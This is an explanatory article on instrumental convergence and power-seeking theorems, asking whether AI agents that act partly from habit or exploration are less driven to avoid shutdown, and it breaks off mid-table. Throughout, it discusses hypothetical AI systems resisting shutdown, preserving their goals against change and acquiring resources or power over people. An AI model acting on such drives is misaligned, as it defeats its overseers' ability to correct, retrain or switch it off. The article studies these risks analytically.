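# Does partial goal-directedness weaken the pressure towards power-seeking?

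## Instrumental convergence and partly goal-directed agents

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a wide range of final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an intermediate (or instrumental) goal is something it values as a means. For example, a robot whose final goal is to play chess and one whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi both need electricity, working hardware and time. Since the late 2000s, writers on AI safety have used this thesis to argue that a system with a harmless goal could still resist shutdown or take resources that people need.

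The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he applies this to a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so being turned off is very bad by its own values, and it will act to prevent it. It will also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, since having more of them helps with almost any goal. And it will protect its goal from being changed, because an agent with a changed goal may work against everything it used to value, as a book-loving agent would if somebody changed its goal to burning books.

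Bostrom (2012) gives the usual statement of the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, the preservation of one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. An agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because surviving lets it keep working towards the goal. Most items on the list are forms of power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from one's current situation. Power-seeking means choosing actions that keep or increase that ability, including avoiding shutdown.

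In his talk, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Animals and people fit that description only part of the time. They also act from habit, try things out and do things for no evident purpose, and current AI systems have analogues of these behaviours. Such agents are partly goal-directed, meaning that only some of their behaviour is under goal-directed control. Under this kind of control, an agent chooses an action because of the outcome it expects and how much it currently values that outcome. Whether partial goal-directedness weakens the push towards power depends on a step in the argument that early statements of the thesis cover only briefly.

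### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's formulation infers that an agent will pursue power from the claim that power would help it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes these claims. He writes that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. He thinks the word "incentivised" obscures the distinction, since it can mean that an agent would benefit from having something or that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it. In his view, people tend to establish the first and then use the word in the second sense.

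In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the same distinction, between what he calls Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. He also identifies a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

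These examples show less than they may seem to. In a discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers that few people devote themselves to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People take power when it is easy to get. Also, in both cases the agent weighs everything up before deciding, so the examples don't show what happens when an agent does no weighing.

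The argument that agents will pursue power because it is useful to them needs an assumption about how they act. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it always takes a course of action whose possible results, weighted by their probabilities, have the highest value by the agent's own standards. He calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" about instrumental rationality, rather than about the content of the agent's goals. The best-known theorems on the subject, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), likewise concern agents that choose optimally. Omohundro defended the assumption by arguing that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources and that a self-improving agent would remove the inconsistencies. Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments.

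Bostrom notes that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal among people today, but that nobody would say people have a "drive" to do it. Unlike hunger, an instrumental reason affects behaviour only when the agent works out that the means serves the end. When an agent doesn't work this out, it may have a good reason that has no effect on what it does.

### What an agent needs in order to seek power

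Carlsmith sets out the conditions under which an AI system would seek power in the way that worries people. These conditions concern the system's agency, its motivation, and the incentives it faces. Partial goal-directedness affects some of them much more than others.

| Prerequisite | What it requires | In a partly goal-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning capability | The agent can search over plans, compare them and carry one out | Present |
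| Planning-driven behaviour | Planning produces the behaviour in the case at hand | Missing some of the time |
| Coherent execution | Later behaviour carries the plan through and does not undermine it | Missing some of the time |
| Inclusive search | The plans under consideration include one that gains power | Missing whenever the agent is not planning |
| Goals about outcomes | Some part of the agent's motivation concerns what happens in the world | Present |
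| Long enough horizon | The agent cares about a future in which power has had time to pay off | Depends on the goal |
| Favourable incentives | The best power-seeking option beats the best alternative, all told | Depends on the goal and the situation |

Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already satisfy many of the conditions on agency and motivation. But he distinguishes the capability to plan from behaviour that results from planning, and points out that a language model might have the capability without the behaviour. Similarly, a person who can draw up an excellent savings plan may still buy lunch out every day from habit. This failure to carry out plans coherently matters most for kinds of power that take many steps to build up, and less for those that need only a moment of planning, such as collecting a cheque from across the street.

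Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, treats agency as a matter of degree. He breaks it into six traits: awareness of oneself as part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their consequences, sensitivity to effects that are large or far off, internal unity behind a single plan, and flexibility when circumstances change. Each trait is a spectrum, and a system can be high on one and low on another. A satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic chooses plans by their consequences to a slight degree, but has little of the other traits. People fall short on unity when they are torn between plans.

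Ngo's scheme describes how much of each of six traits an agent has. An agent could score high on all six whenever it plans, yet plan only one time in three. To describe an agent that mixes planning with habit, we therefore also need to know what share of its behaviour comes from planning.

He also points out that agents can gain power without aiming at it. A program might trade shares very well without understanding how its wealth affects society. Evolution gave people short-term drives, including one towards power itself, so it is hard to tell how much people seek influence because they have reasoned that it is useful. Removing an agent's ability to plan therefore removes only one of the ways it could gain power.

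### A machine with an off switch

In a simple example, a machine's operators are about to switch it off. It can accept and stay off permanently, or avoid shutdown and choose any one of nine other outcomes. Avoiding shutdown always works and carries no penalty. The machine's goal assigns a value to each of the ten outcomes and to nothing else.

This example is deliberately generous to the thesis because it leaves out the drawbacks that keep Gallow from pursuing a billion, the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, and any risk of failure. If every ranking of the ten outcomes is equally likely, "off" comes first in only one ranking out of ten, so staying on serves most goals. How the machine chooses remains open.

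A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Under a fully goal-directed policy, the machine compares "off" with the best of the other nine outcomes and chooses whichever is better. Under a mixed policy, it does this with some probability, and the rest of the time another process chooses the action.

Researchers who study learning distinguish between model-based and model-free control. In model-based control, the agent uses a model of the world to work out the consequences of its actions. In model-free control, it acts on stored values or action tendencies learned from past reward, the signal that scores how well things went. Both may lead to the same action in familiar circumstances, but they can lead to different actions when something changes. For instance, when an outcome is no longer worth having, a stored tendency to pursue it remains until new experience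 corrects it.

An agent can be partly goal-directed in several ways.

A **habit** is a response that a situation triggers because of past repetition or reward, whatever the outcome is now worth. If training has rewarded the machine thousands of times for accepting shutdown at the end of a shift, it may go on accepting even when one of the nine outcomes would serve its goal better. If training rewarded it for staying on instead, it may avoid shutdown even when its goal ranks "off" first. Habit therefore weakens the link between an agent's goal and its actions, and can make the agent either more or less likely to avoid shutdown, depending on what it has practised.

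**Exploration.** The machine may act to find out what happens, or vary its actions to sample ones it has not tried. Some exploration is goal-directed. Bostrom counts information among the things agents have instrumental reason to value, and an agent that investigates the nine outcomes to choose well among them is pursuing its goal. Random variation departs more clearly from goal-directedness, because a randomly chosen action does not depend on its expected outcome.

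**Spontaneous activity** is behaviour with no evident external cue, reward or assigned task to prompt it, as when an animal with food and shelter wanders about. The behaviour may still have a purpose that an observer has missed.

**Goal drift.** Over a long task, an agent may gradually depart from its assigned goal. Unlike in the other cases, the agent may still be planning at every moment, but for a different goal. If it has only exchanged one ranking of the ten outcomes for another, staying on is as likely to serve the new ranking as the old, and the thesis still applies. Drift does count against the claim that agents tend to preserve their goals. Bostrom concedes that people often seem happy to let their final goals change, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

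### Weak, divided and modest agents

It is easy to mistake other conditions for partial goal-directedness, and they affect power-seeking by different routes.

An agent can be fully goal-directed but not very capable. A poor chess program, for example, may choose every move by searching for a win but search badly. Such an agent may overlook power because it fails to see how power would be useful, and Bostrom expects that obstacle to shrink as intelligence grows. Habit, by contrast, can lead an agent away from its goal even when the agent knows how to achieve it. A skilled driver may turn towards the old office on the first morning of a new job despite knowing where the new one is.

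Having several goals is also different from being only partly goal-directed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that stories about instrumental convergence picture a unitary optimiser with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as people pursue many aims, some of them conflicting, depending on context. That is a fair description of people, but it conflates the two properties. An agent that weighs many aims against one another and always acts on the balance, as Thorstad does about the bank, is still fully goal-directed. An agent is only partly goal-directed if its behaviour sometimes fails to follow from that balance, however many aims it has.

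A modest goal also doesn't make an agent only partly goal-directed. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, an expected-utility maximiser could use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the last, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Its behaviour is extreme because it pursues even tiny gains without fail. An agent with the same goal that planned only occasionally might make its paperclips, check them once and stop.

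### Three senses of instrumental pressure

Instrumental pressure is the degree to which having goals pushes an agent towards power. The term can refer to an incentive, a single decision or the result of many decisions, and partial goal-directedness may affect each differently.

Understood as an incentive, the pressure on the machine is the amount by which staying on would serve its goal better than "off". A habit of accepting shutdown does not change this amount, but how the machine would choose after staying on can. Tarsney values a position on the assumption that the agent will keep maximising once it gets there. Option value, the gain from having several outcomes to choose from later instead of one, depends on this assumption. If the machine would pick among the nine outcomes at random, staying on is worth their average to it rather than the best of them, so the incentive is smaller.

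For a single decision, the pressure is how much the machine's goals raise the probability that it avoids shutdown. This depends directly on how much of the decision those goals control and on what determines the rest, which could be a habit of compliance, a habit of evasion, or chance.

Over many decisions, where a partly goal-directed agent ends up depends heavily on which steps it can reverse. If shutdown is permanent and the operators try to shut the agent down every evening, it stops running for good the first time it complies, however carefully it planned on the other evenings. But an agent that passes up a hundred chances to seize power needs to plan on only one occasion if the seizure is permanent.

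## What the power-seeking theorems require of an agent

The count of rankings for the machine with an off switch is a small example of a power-seeking theorem. These theorems show that, for certain kinds of agent, more goals favour keeping options open than favour giving them up. The earliest theorems apply only to agents that always act optimally. Later ones drop that condition, and their remaining conditions determine whether they apply to an agent that pursues its goal only part of the time.

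### Power and optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* models the environment as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, in which each action takes the agent to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's goal. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step away counts relative to the same reward now. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of discounted reward.

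The power of a state s is, roughly, how well an agent could do from there if it acted optimally, averaged over a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, and V*(s, γ) is the total reward that an optimal policy for R collects from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't control it. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

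Suppose that each of the machine's ten outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1, and that the outcome it reaches lasts forever. Once the machine is off, it has one outcome, worth 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. While it is on, it can pick the best of the other nine, which is worth 9/10 on average. With only two outcomes to choose from, the average would be 2/3, so the later options add much less than the early ones. These figures assume that the machine always picks the best outcome available. If it chose at random among the nine, it would average 1/2, the same as when it is off.

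An action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. But a state's power depends on which goals are averaged over. If the only goal considered rewards nothing but being off, the "off" state has the most power. The paper avoids this problem by permuting the goals. A reward function's orbit is the set of all versions made by reassigning its rewards among the states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour it as favour the alternative.

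Suppose that two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and that everything the agent could do after the second has an exact counterpart after the first. Then, at every discount rate, the first action is optimal for most reward functions, and it also tends to lead to more power. Few environments have such exact counterparts, so the paper adds a result for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. For these agents, only where they end up matters, and they tend not to end up in any one state when they could settle in others instead. Shutdown is a state that the agent can't leave, so for most reward functions the optimal policy never enters it. The result is weaker for states that the agent can leave. For example, a robot will tend not to stay in the middle of a room for ever, but it may well stop there on its way.

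These theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and the results as they stand don't apply to an agent that sometimes acts from habit. In some environments, seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. The further claim that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

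### Retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. In an example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can finish at an apple or a cherry if he goes right. Death is the best outcome in two of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. In either case, swapping death's utility with the apple's gives an assignment in which survival is best, and swapping it with the cherry's gives another.

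The general argument replaces the utility function with any parameter that a decision procedure takes as its input. Let A be a smaller set of outcomes, such as death, and B a larger one, such as the two fruits. A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for every parameter setting that makes it more likely to choose from A, there are n permutations of that setting that meet these conditions:

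- Each permutation makes the procedure more likely to choose from B than from A.
- Each one produces a setting that is allowed, since there may be reasons to exclude some settings in advance.
- Different permutations never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

Each setting that favours A is matched with n settings that favour B, and no two settings that favour A share a match. So each orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as favour A, and B is at least as likely as A in at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit. For Pac-Man n is 2, and for the machine with the off switch it is 9. Turner and Tadepalli also prove the earlier paper's conjecture that if one direction offers 500 times as many options as another, it is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

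The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under six procedures. Each of the first three rows covers two of the six assignments, because it makes no difference which fruit has which utility.

| Utility of death | Utilities of the fruits | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann-rational | Satisficer | Random outcome | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0 |
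| 5 | 10 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |

A Boltzmann-rational agent usually picks the best outcome but sometimes picks a worse one. It chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility and T is a "temperature" (1 in the table). A higher temperature makes the choice more random. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, here those with a utility of at least 3. It is more likely to survive than to die in two of the six assignments, equally likely in four and less likely in none, which is enough for the theorem. The minimiser always picks the worst outcome, and it too survives in four of the six assignments.

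Turner and Tadepalli prove the same for an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best of them, and for quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the options by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the best tenth. Their proof requires the quantilizer to start from a uniform prior, which gives every option equal weight before ranking. The proof doesn't extend to a prior based on what people ordinarily do, which would favour some options regardless of their utility. More generally, the theorem covers any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options.

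If a procedure treats outcomes alike except for their utilities, then over all the permutations it must land on each outcome equally often. Its average chance of survival is therefore the share of outcomes in which Pac-Man survives, which explains the two-thirds in the bottom row of the table. How closely the procedure follows its goal doesn't change that average, but it does change how much the result depends on the goal. The maximiser always dies when death is best and never otherwise, while the random chooser dies a third of the time whatever its utilities. Similarly, the machine with ten outcomes would avoid shutdown nine times out of ten on average, whether it maximised, satisficed or chose at random. So when an agent chooses directly among outcomes, making it follow its goal less closely doesn't in itself make it less likely, on average, to avoid shutdown.

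The stubborn chooser always goes to the ghost, whatever its utilities, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply. The random chooser also ignores its utilities, but it qualifies on a technicality. The definition requires permutations only for settings that favour death, and the random chooser has no such settings because it survives with probability 2/3 under all of them. A chooser that always took the cherry would qualify for the same reason. An agent can therefore be retargetable from death to survival, in the formal sense, without responding to its goal at all, but not if it leans towards the smaller set regardless of its goal. A habit of accepting shutdown is a lean of this kind, and whether an agent that follows the habit only sometimes still qualifies depends on how often it does so.

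### Choosing outcomes and making moves

The random chooser in the table picks a final outcome at random and then brings it about, which is very different from moving at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a randomly chosen destination and randomly turning the steering wheel.

They develop the point with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player avoids deadly traps and collects treasure using five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Far more screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the player has left the first room, because there are more places to be and more combinations of items and points. So a procedure that picks one of the possible final screens at random, and then plays whatever moves lead to it, will almost always leave the room. Pressing buttons at random is much less likely to get the player out. If a route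 requires ten particular moves in a row, random play will produce them about once in ten million attempts.

All the imperfect procedures in the table therefore err only in choosing a destination, and they always reach the one they choose. A partly goal-directed agent may well choose a sensible destination but fall back into a routine on the way.

The results also depend on whether the agent's goal concerns its actions or their outcomes. Suppose a maximiser has five opening moves, and only "down" keeps the player alive. With random preferences over outcomes, it will usually choose "down", because most outcomes require the player to be alive. But if its random preferences are over the moves themselves, whatever they lead to, the player will usually die, because at least four times as many reward functions favour some other move. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less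 worrying than retargetability over outcomes, and also less useful in practice. Habits attach responses to situations, so in this respect they are closer to preferences over moves.

### Why better exploration makes training more retargetable

For an agent that learns, the procedure is the training process, and the parameter is the reward function the designers give it. Training is retargetable if changing the reward changes where the trained agent ends up. Any power-seeking is a property of the trained policy.

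In a simple case, a learning algorithm tries out the five opening moves of Montezuma's Revenge. It usually repeats the best move found so far, but sometimes tries one at random. After a fixed number of trials, it settles on the move with the highest estimated reward. Given enough trials, it will almost certainly have tried every move, and it will then choose as a maximiser would. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this procedure is 4-fold retargetable away from "down". The random exploration ends with training, and the resulting policy is goal-directed.

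Longer games make exploration harder. Suppose the agent gets a fixed reward at the end of an episode for each item on the screen, with different amounts for keys, swords, torches and amulets. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room. No choice of item rewards can change that, because rewards the agent never encounters can't affect what it learns.

Turner and Tadepalli then imagine an algorithm that can also explore the next three rooms, so it can reach a sword there as well as the key in the first room. If it learns to stay in the first room, it must be because the key is worth more than the sword. Swapping the two rewards will send it out to fetch the sword, so the training is now retargetable away from the first room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better and can probably cover the entire level, so they expect it to be even more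 retargetable.

They speculate that this holds generally, and that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can direct them at many different results. On this view, most reward functions will produce power-seeking agents once training is good enough to find the outcomes that require power. The reasoning about Montezuma's Revenge is partly informal, and they trained no agents to test it, but it shows that exploration can have opposite effects at different stages. Random variation during training, or a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, can widen the range of outcomes a policy can reach, while random variation in the finished agent's actions makes it less likely to complete a long route to any of them.

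### Goals that fit the training

Counting permutations treats every version of a goal equally, but training favours goals that lead to good behaviour in training situations. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the tendency to avoid shutdown remains after this selection.

The states of the environment divide into those that the agent visits in training and those that it doesn't. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is optimal in every state it visited. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the coin. In that test, the agent ignored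 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent then enters a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. From there it can't get back to any state it saw in training. Some of the states it can reach are recurrent, meaning that some policy keeps returning to them. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative and that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once.

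Suppose that the discount rate is 0.9, and that the agent can reach a certain recurrent state in one step and stay there. Staying there is worth 10 times the state's reward, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If the reward is 12 for shutdown and 1 for the recurrent state, shutdown is worth more, at 12 compared with 10. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and the recurrent state is worth 120. The new reward function fits the training data exactly as well as the old one, because the swap doesn't change the reward of any state that the agent visited in training.

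Each recurrent state for which the discount rate is high enough provides another swap of this kind. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine states, that is at least nine goals out of ten. As the discount rate approaches 1, more recurrent states qualify and the proportion rises. Shutdown is less attractive here than in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, whereas in that paper an agent in a terminal state keeps collecting that state's reward forever.

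To turn a proportion of goals into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects a goal at random from the compatible set. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, by which they mean internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes that work like a reward function. This second assumption matters most for a partly goal-directed agent. An agent with only good habits could behave perfectly in every training state, and many reward functions would fit its behaviour there. But in the new state, its habits would determine its behaviour rather than any of those reward functions, and the theorem gives no probability for what it would do there.

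The random selection has drawn criticism too. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) imagines someone coming across another person's pet albino snake, unattended. Most people would walk away, even if they had never been in that situation, and the further option of using the snake to scare children wouldn't make them much less likely to do so. But if every goal that fitted their past behaviour were equally likely, they would steal the snake at least half the time, and each further bad option would make them less likely to walk away. Thorstad argues that AI systems, like people, learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned what theft is and won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

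This is a strong objection to the figure of n/(n + 1). If an agent's goal attaches value to features that old and new states share, nobody can swap the values of two new states without changing other values. Many of the permuted goals could never result from the training. But the agent may still resist shutdown, depending on which features the training taught it to value. An agent that has learned to finish tasks despite interruptions may treat a shutdown request as one more interruption. Thorstad accepts that training systems with more experience of shutdown requests could make them safer.

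### Thorstad's objections to counting goals

In his other paper, Thorstad objects to the counting. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a counterpart of everything the agent could do outside. The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* then imply that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

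Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They can accept the conclusion, in which case telling agents about Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much the same and would value them similarly. He has some sympathy with this reply, but he thinks it abandons the counting argument. If a big network can replace a shutdown state without changing how the agent behaves, then we can predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states.

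The same trick works on the machine with the off switch. We can divide "off" into a hundred variants that differ only in the position of a dial. If every ranking of the resulting 109 outcomes is equally likely, some variant of "off" comes first in 100 of every 109 rankings. Almost nobody would conclude from this that the machine prefers to be off, because hardly any realistic goal would depend on the dial's position.

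The best reply is to accept that the agent would see through Dreamland and adjust the count accordingly. Turner and Tadepalli allow for restrictions on which parameter settings are possible. If the only possible goals are ones that value every state of Dreamland equally, most of the permutations that favour Dreamland are no longer allowed. Dreamland then counts for about as much as a single shutdown state, while outcomes that possible goals can value differently still count separately. This rescues the method, but the count now depends on knowing which differences between outcomes an agent's goal could respond to, and we can't learn that from mathematics.

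Thorstad also argues that facts about permuted goals are "motivationally inert". An agent whose goal ranks shutdown first will shut down, even if most permutations of that goal favour staying on, because it maximises the goal it has. A possible reply is that the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other goals. Thorstad answers with an example in which an old lady needs help crossing the street, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had that goal. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but it does almost nothing to make him a criminal.

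This is correct about a particular agent with known goals, but Tarsney interprets the permutations differently. For Tarsney, random goals represent the ignorance of the person making the prediction. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no grounds for thinking that it values one outcome more than another, and so should treat any assignment of utilities as just as likely as its permutations. Thorstad knows a lot about his own values, and his readers can guess at them. People know much less about the goals of a new AI system that they can't reliably inspect.

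*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges, though, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some permutations may be more likely than others. Suppose someone is 90% confident that training has made the machine rank "off" first whenever its operators want to shut it down, and has no idea what it values otherwise. They should expect it to avoid shutdown about 9% of the time, which is nine-tenths of the remaining 10%. The theorems apply only to the probability left for goals we know nothing about, and its size depends on how well training works. Tarsney says explicitly that he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

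Even a sound prediction that an agent will stay switched on doesn't establish that it will take power from people. As Thorstad points out, an agent might want power, in the theorems' sense, to save the whales. Showing that an agent keeping its options open will also disempower humanity requires a separate argument about its goals and what people could do to obstruct them.

### Weaker biases and incomplete rankings

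Of the results discussed so far, only Turner and Tadepalli's extends to agents that do not always choose the best option. Like Krakovna and Kramar, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* assumes optimal policies, which maximise expected reward. Gallow and Tarsney assume that the agent maximises expected utility, and even then they reach weaker conclusions than Bostrom did.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He finds that Sia would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her present desires, and choices that give her more options later. A bias here means only that she is more likely to choose an act than if she picked at random, so a probability of 11% would count on a menu of ten acts. He finds no reason to think she would more likely than not choose to promote her own survival,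 enhance her cognition or acquire resources. For instance, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by stopping to acquire resources.

The bias against chance arises because a gamble's expected utility is an average over its possible results, and averages tend to be less extreme than single values. A guaranteed outcome is therefore more likely than a gamble to be either the best or the worst option, and a maximiser chooses only the best. For example, an agent might have three options, one guaranteed outcome and two 50/50 gambles between different outcomes. If the value of every outcome is drawn independently from the same bell curve, the guaranteed outcome is the best option about 37% of the time, slightly more than a third.

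This bias can work against the one towards having more choices. An early action that leads to many later choices is part of more possible plans, so the best plan is more likely to include it. But the action may also leave more to chance. In a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a particular decision. The machine with the off switch avoids this difficulty only because its choice leaves nothing to chance.

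Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents will seek power. He compares positions by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) they make available. In the simplest sense, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. An expected-utility maximiser with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Survival usually gives an agent more power than destruction in this sense, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, and so obtain roughly the same lottery as if it had been destroyed.

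In a stronger sense, one position is more powerful than another if the agent can take any lottery the other offers and move at least a little probability from any outcome to any other. This lets the agent improve on every such lottery, whatever it wants. More money or computing power might have this effect. An agent with random goals will choose the more powerful position with probability 1, and will even accept a small risk of a bad result to get there. The exception is an agent that values every outcome equally, which Tarsney sets aside as having no real goals.

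Most real choices don't fit either description, because each option closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling the outcomes, so that only the range of available lotteries matters, not the particular outcomes they involve. This yields weaker predictions. If a position offers more lotteries after relabelling, the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, but the odds may be even. If it offers an improvement in every direction after relabelling, the agent is more likely than not to choose it, but no longer certain to.

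He then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with anything except one terrible outcome prefers the first position, because it is certain to be satisfied there and has only an 11/12 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 there and 1/9 in the first. Which position gives more useful power therefore depends on how easy the agent is to please, and someone who doesn't know its goals doesn't know how easy it is to please.

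Agents might also care about how they gain power. Tarsney notes that if agents can be averse to seeking power, we can't say that any agent is certain to choose it. But if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it, so it might still be more likely than not to choose power. As with the permuted goals, this depends on our remaining ignorant of the agent's preferences, and designers who succeed in training an aversion into an agent remove some of that ignorance.

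The theorems' predictions become firmer when an agent could obtain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer to be in any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. So if future AI agents have a good chance of gaining that much power, we can predict a good deal about what they will do from instrumental convergence, unless they already expect to do very well without it or pursuing it has very serious drawbacks. We can predict much less if they live in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have limited control, and where pursuing power is risky and rules out other goods, such as a quiet private life. Unless near-absolute power is available in a single step, an agent would have to follow a plan for a long time to get it, so an agent that often lapses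 from its plans may be poorly placed to gain the kind of power about which the theorems predict most.

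## A worked model of an agent that pursues its goal only part of the time

The power-seeking theorems count the goals that favour staying on. They don't give the probability that an agent will avoid shutdown if it sometimes acts from habit. A small model can give that probability for the machine with the off switch. The model uses illustrative round numbers and is not a published result or a measurement of any real agent.

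### One decision

With probability h, a habit chooses the machine's action, whatever its goal, and keeps the machine on with probability b. The rest of the time, the machine picks its best outcome among "off" and n others. If every ranking of the outcomes is equally likely, "off" comes first in one ranking out of n + 1. Averaged over goals, the probability that the machine stays on is therefore

P(stay on) = (1 − h) × n/(n + 1) + h × b

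With nine other outcomes and no habit, the probability that the machine stays on is 0.90. If habit controls half of its decisions, the probability is 0.45 if the machine has practised always accepting shutdown, 0.70 if it has practised accepting half the time, and 0.95 if it has practised always avoiding shutdown. Habit makes the machine less likely to stay on only if b, the probability that it avoids shutdown when acting from habit, is below 0.9.

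Compared with habit alone, acting on its goals half the time raises the machine's probability of staying on from 0 to 0.45 in the first case and from 0.50 to 0.70 in the second. In the third case, it lowers the probability from 1 to 0.95, because one goal in ten favours being off.

The theorems' predictions get stronger as the number of outcomes grows, but that number affects only the first term of the formula. If the machine accepts shutdown from habit half the time, increasing the number of other outcomes from nine to 999 raises the probability that it avoids shutdown only from 0.45 to just under 0.50.

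The model's weakest assumption is that goals are symmetric, meaning that every ranking is equally likely. Thorstad argues that counting permuted goals reveals little about what an agent will do. Readers who agree with him can replace n/(n + 1) with their own probability that the machine's goal favours staying on. Someone who is 90% confident that training has made the machine rank "off" first would use 0.09, as before. When the goal is probably safe, as it is here, making the machine less goal-directed can make it more dangerous. If an evasive habit controlled half of this machine's decisions, it would avoid shutdown about 55% of the time instead of 9%.

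### What a count of goals leaves out

Suppose the habit always accepts shutdown. If the machine's goal ranks "off" first, it always shuts down. If its goal ranks anything else first, it stays on with probability 1 − h. So staying on is more likely than shutting down for nine goals out of ten, as long as h is below one half.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem counts only how many versions of a goal make one of the two more likely than the other. The table shows how this count differs from the average probability.

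| Probability that habit acts (h) | Average probability of staying on | Goals for which staying on is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9 in 10 |
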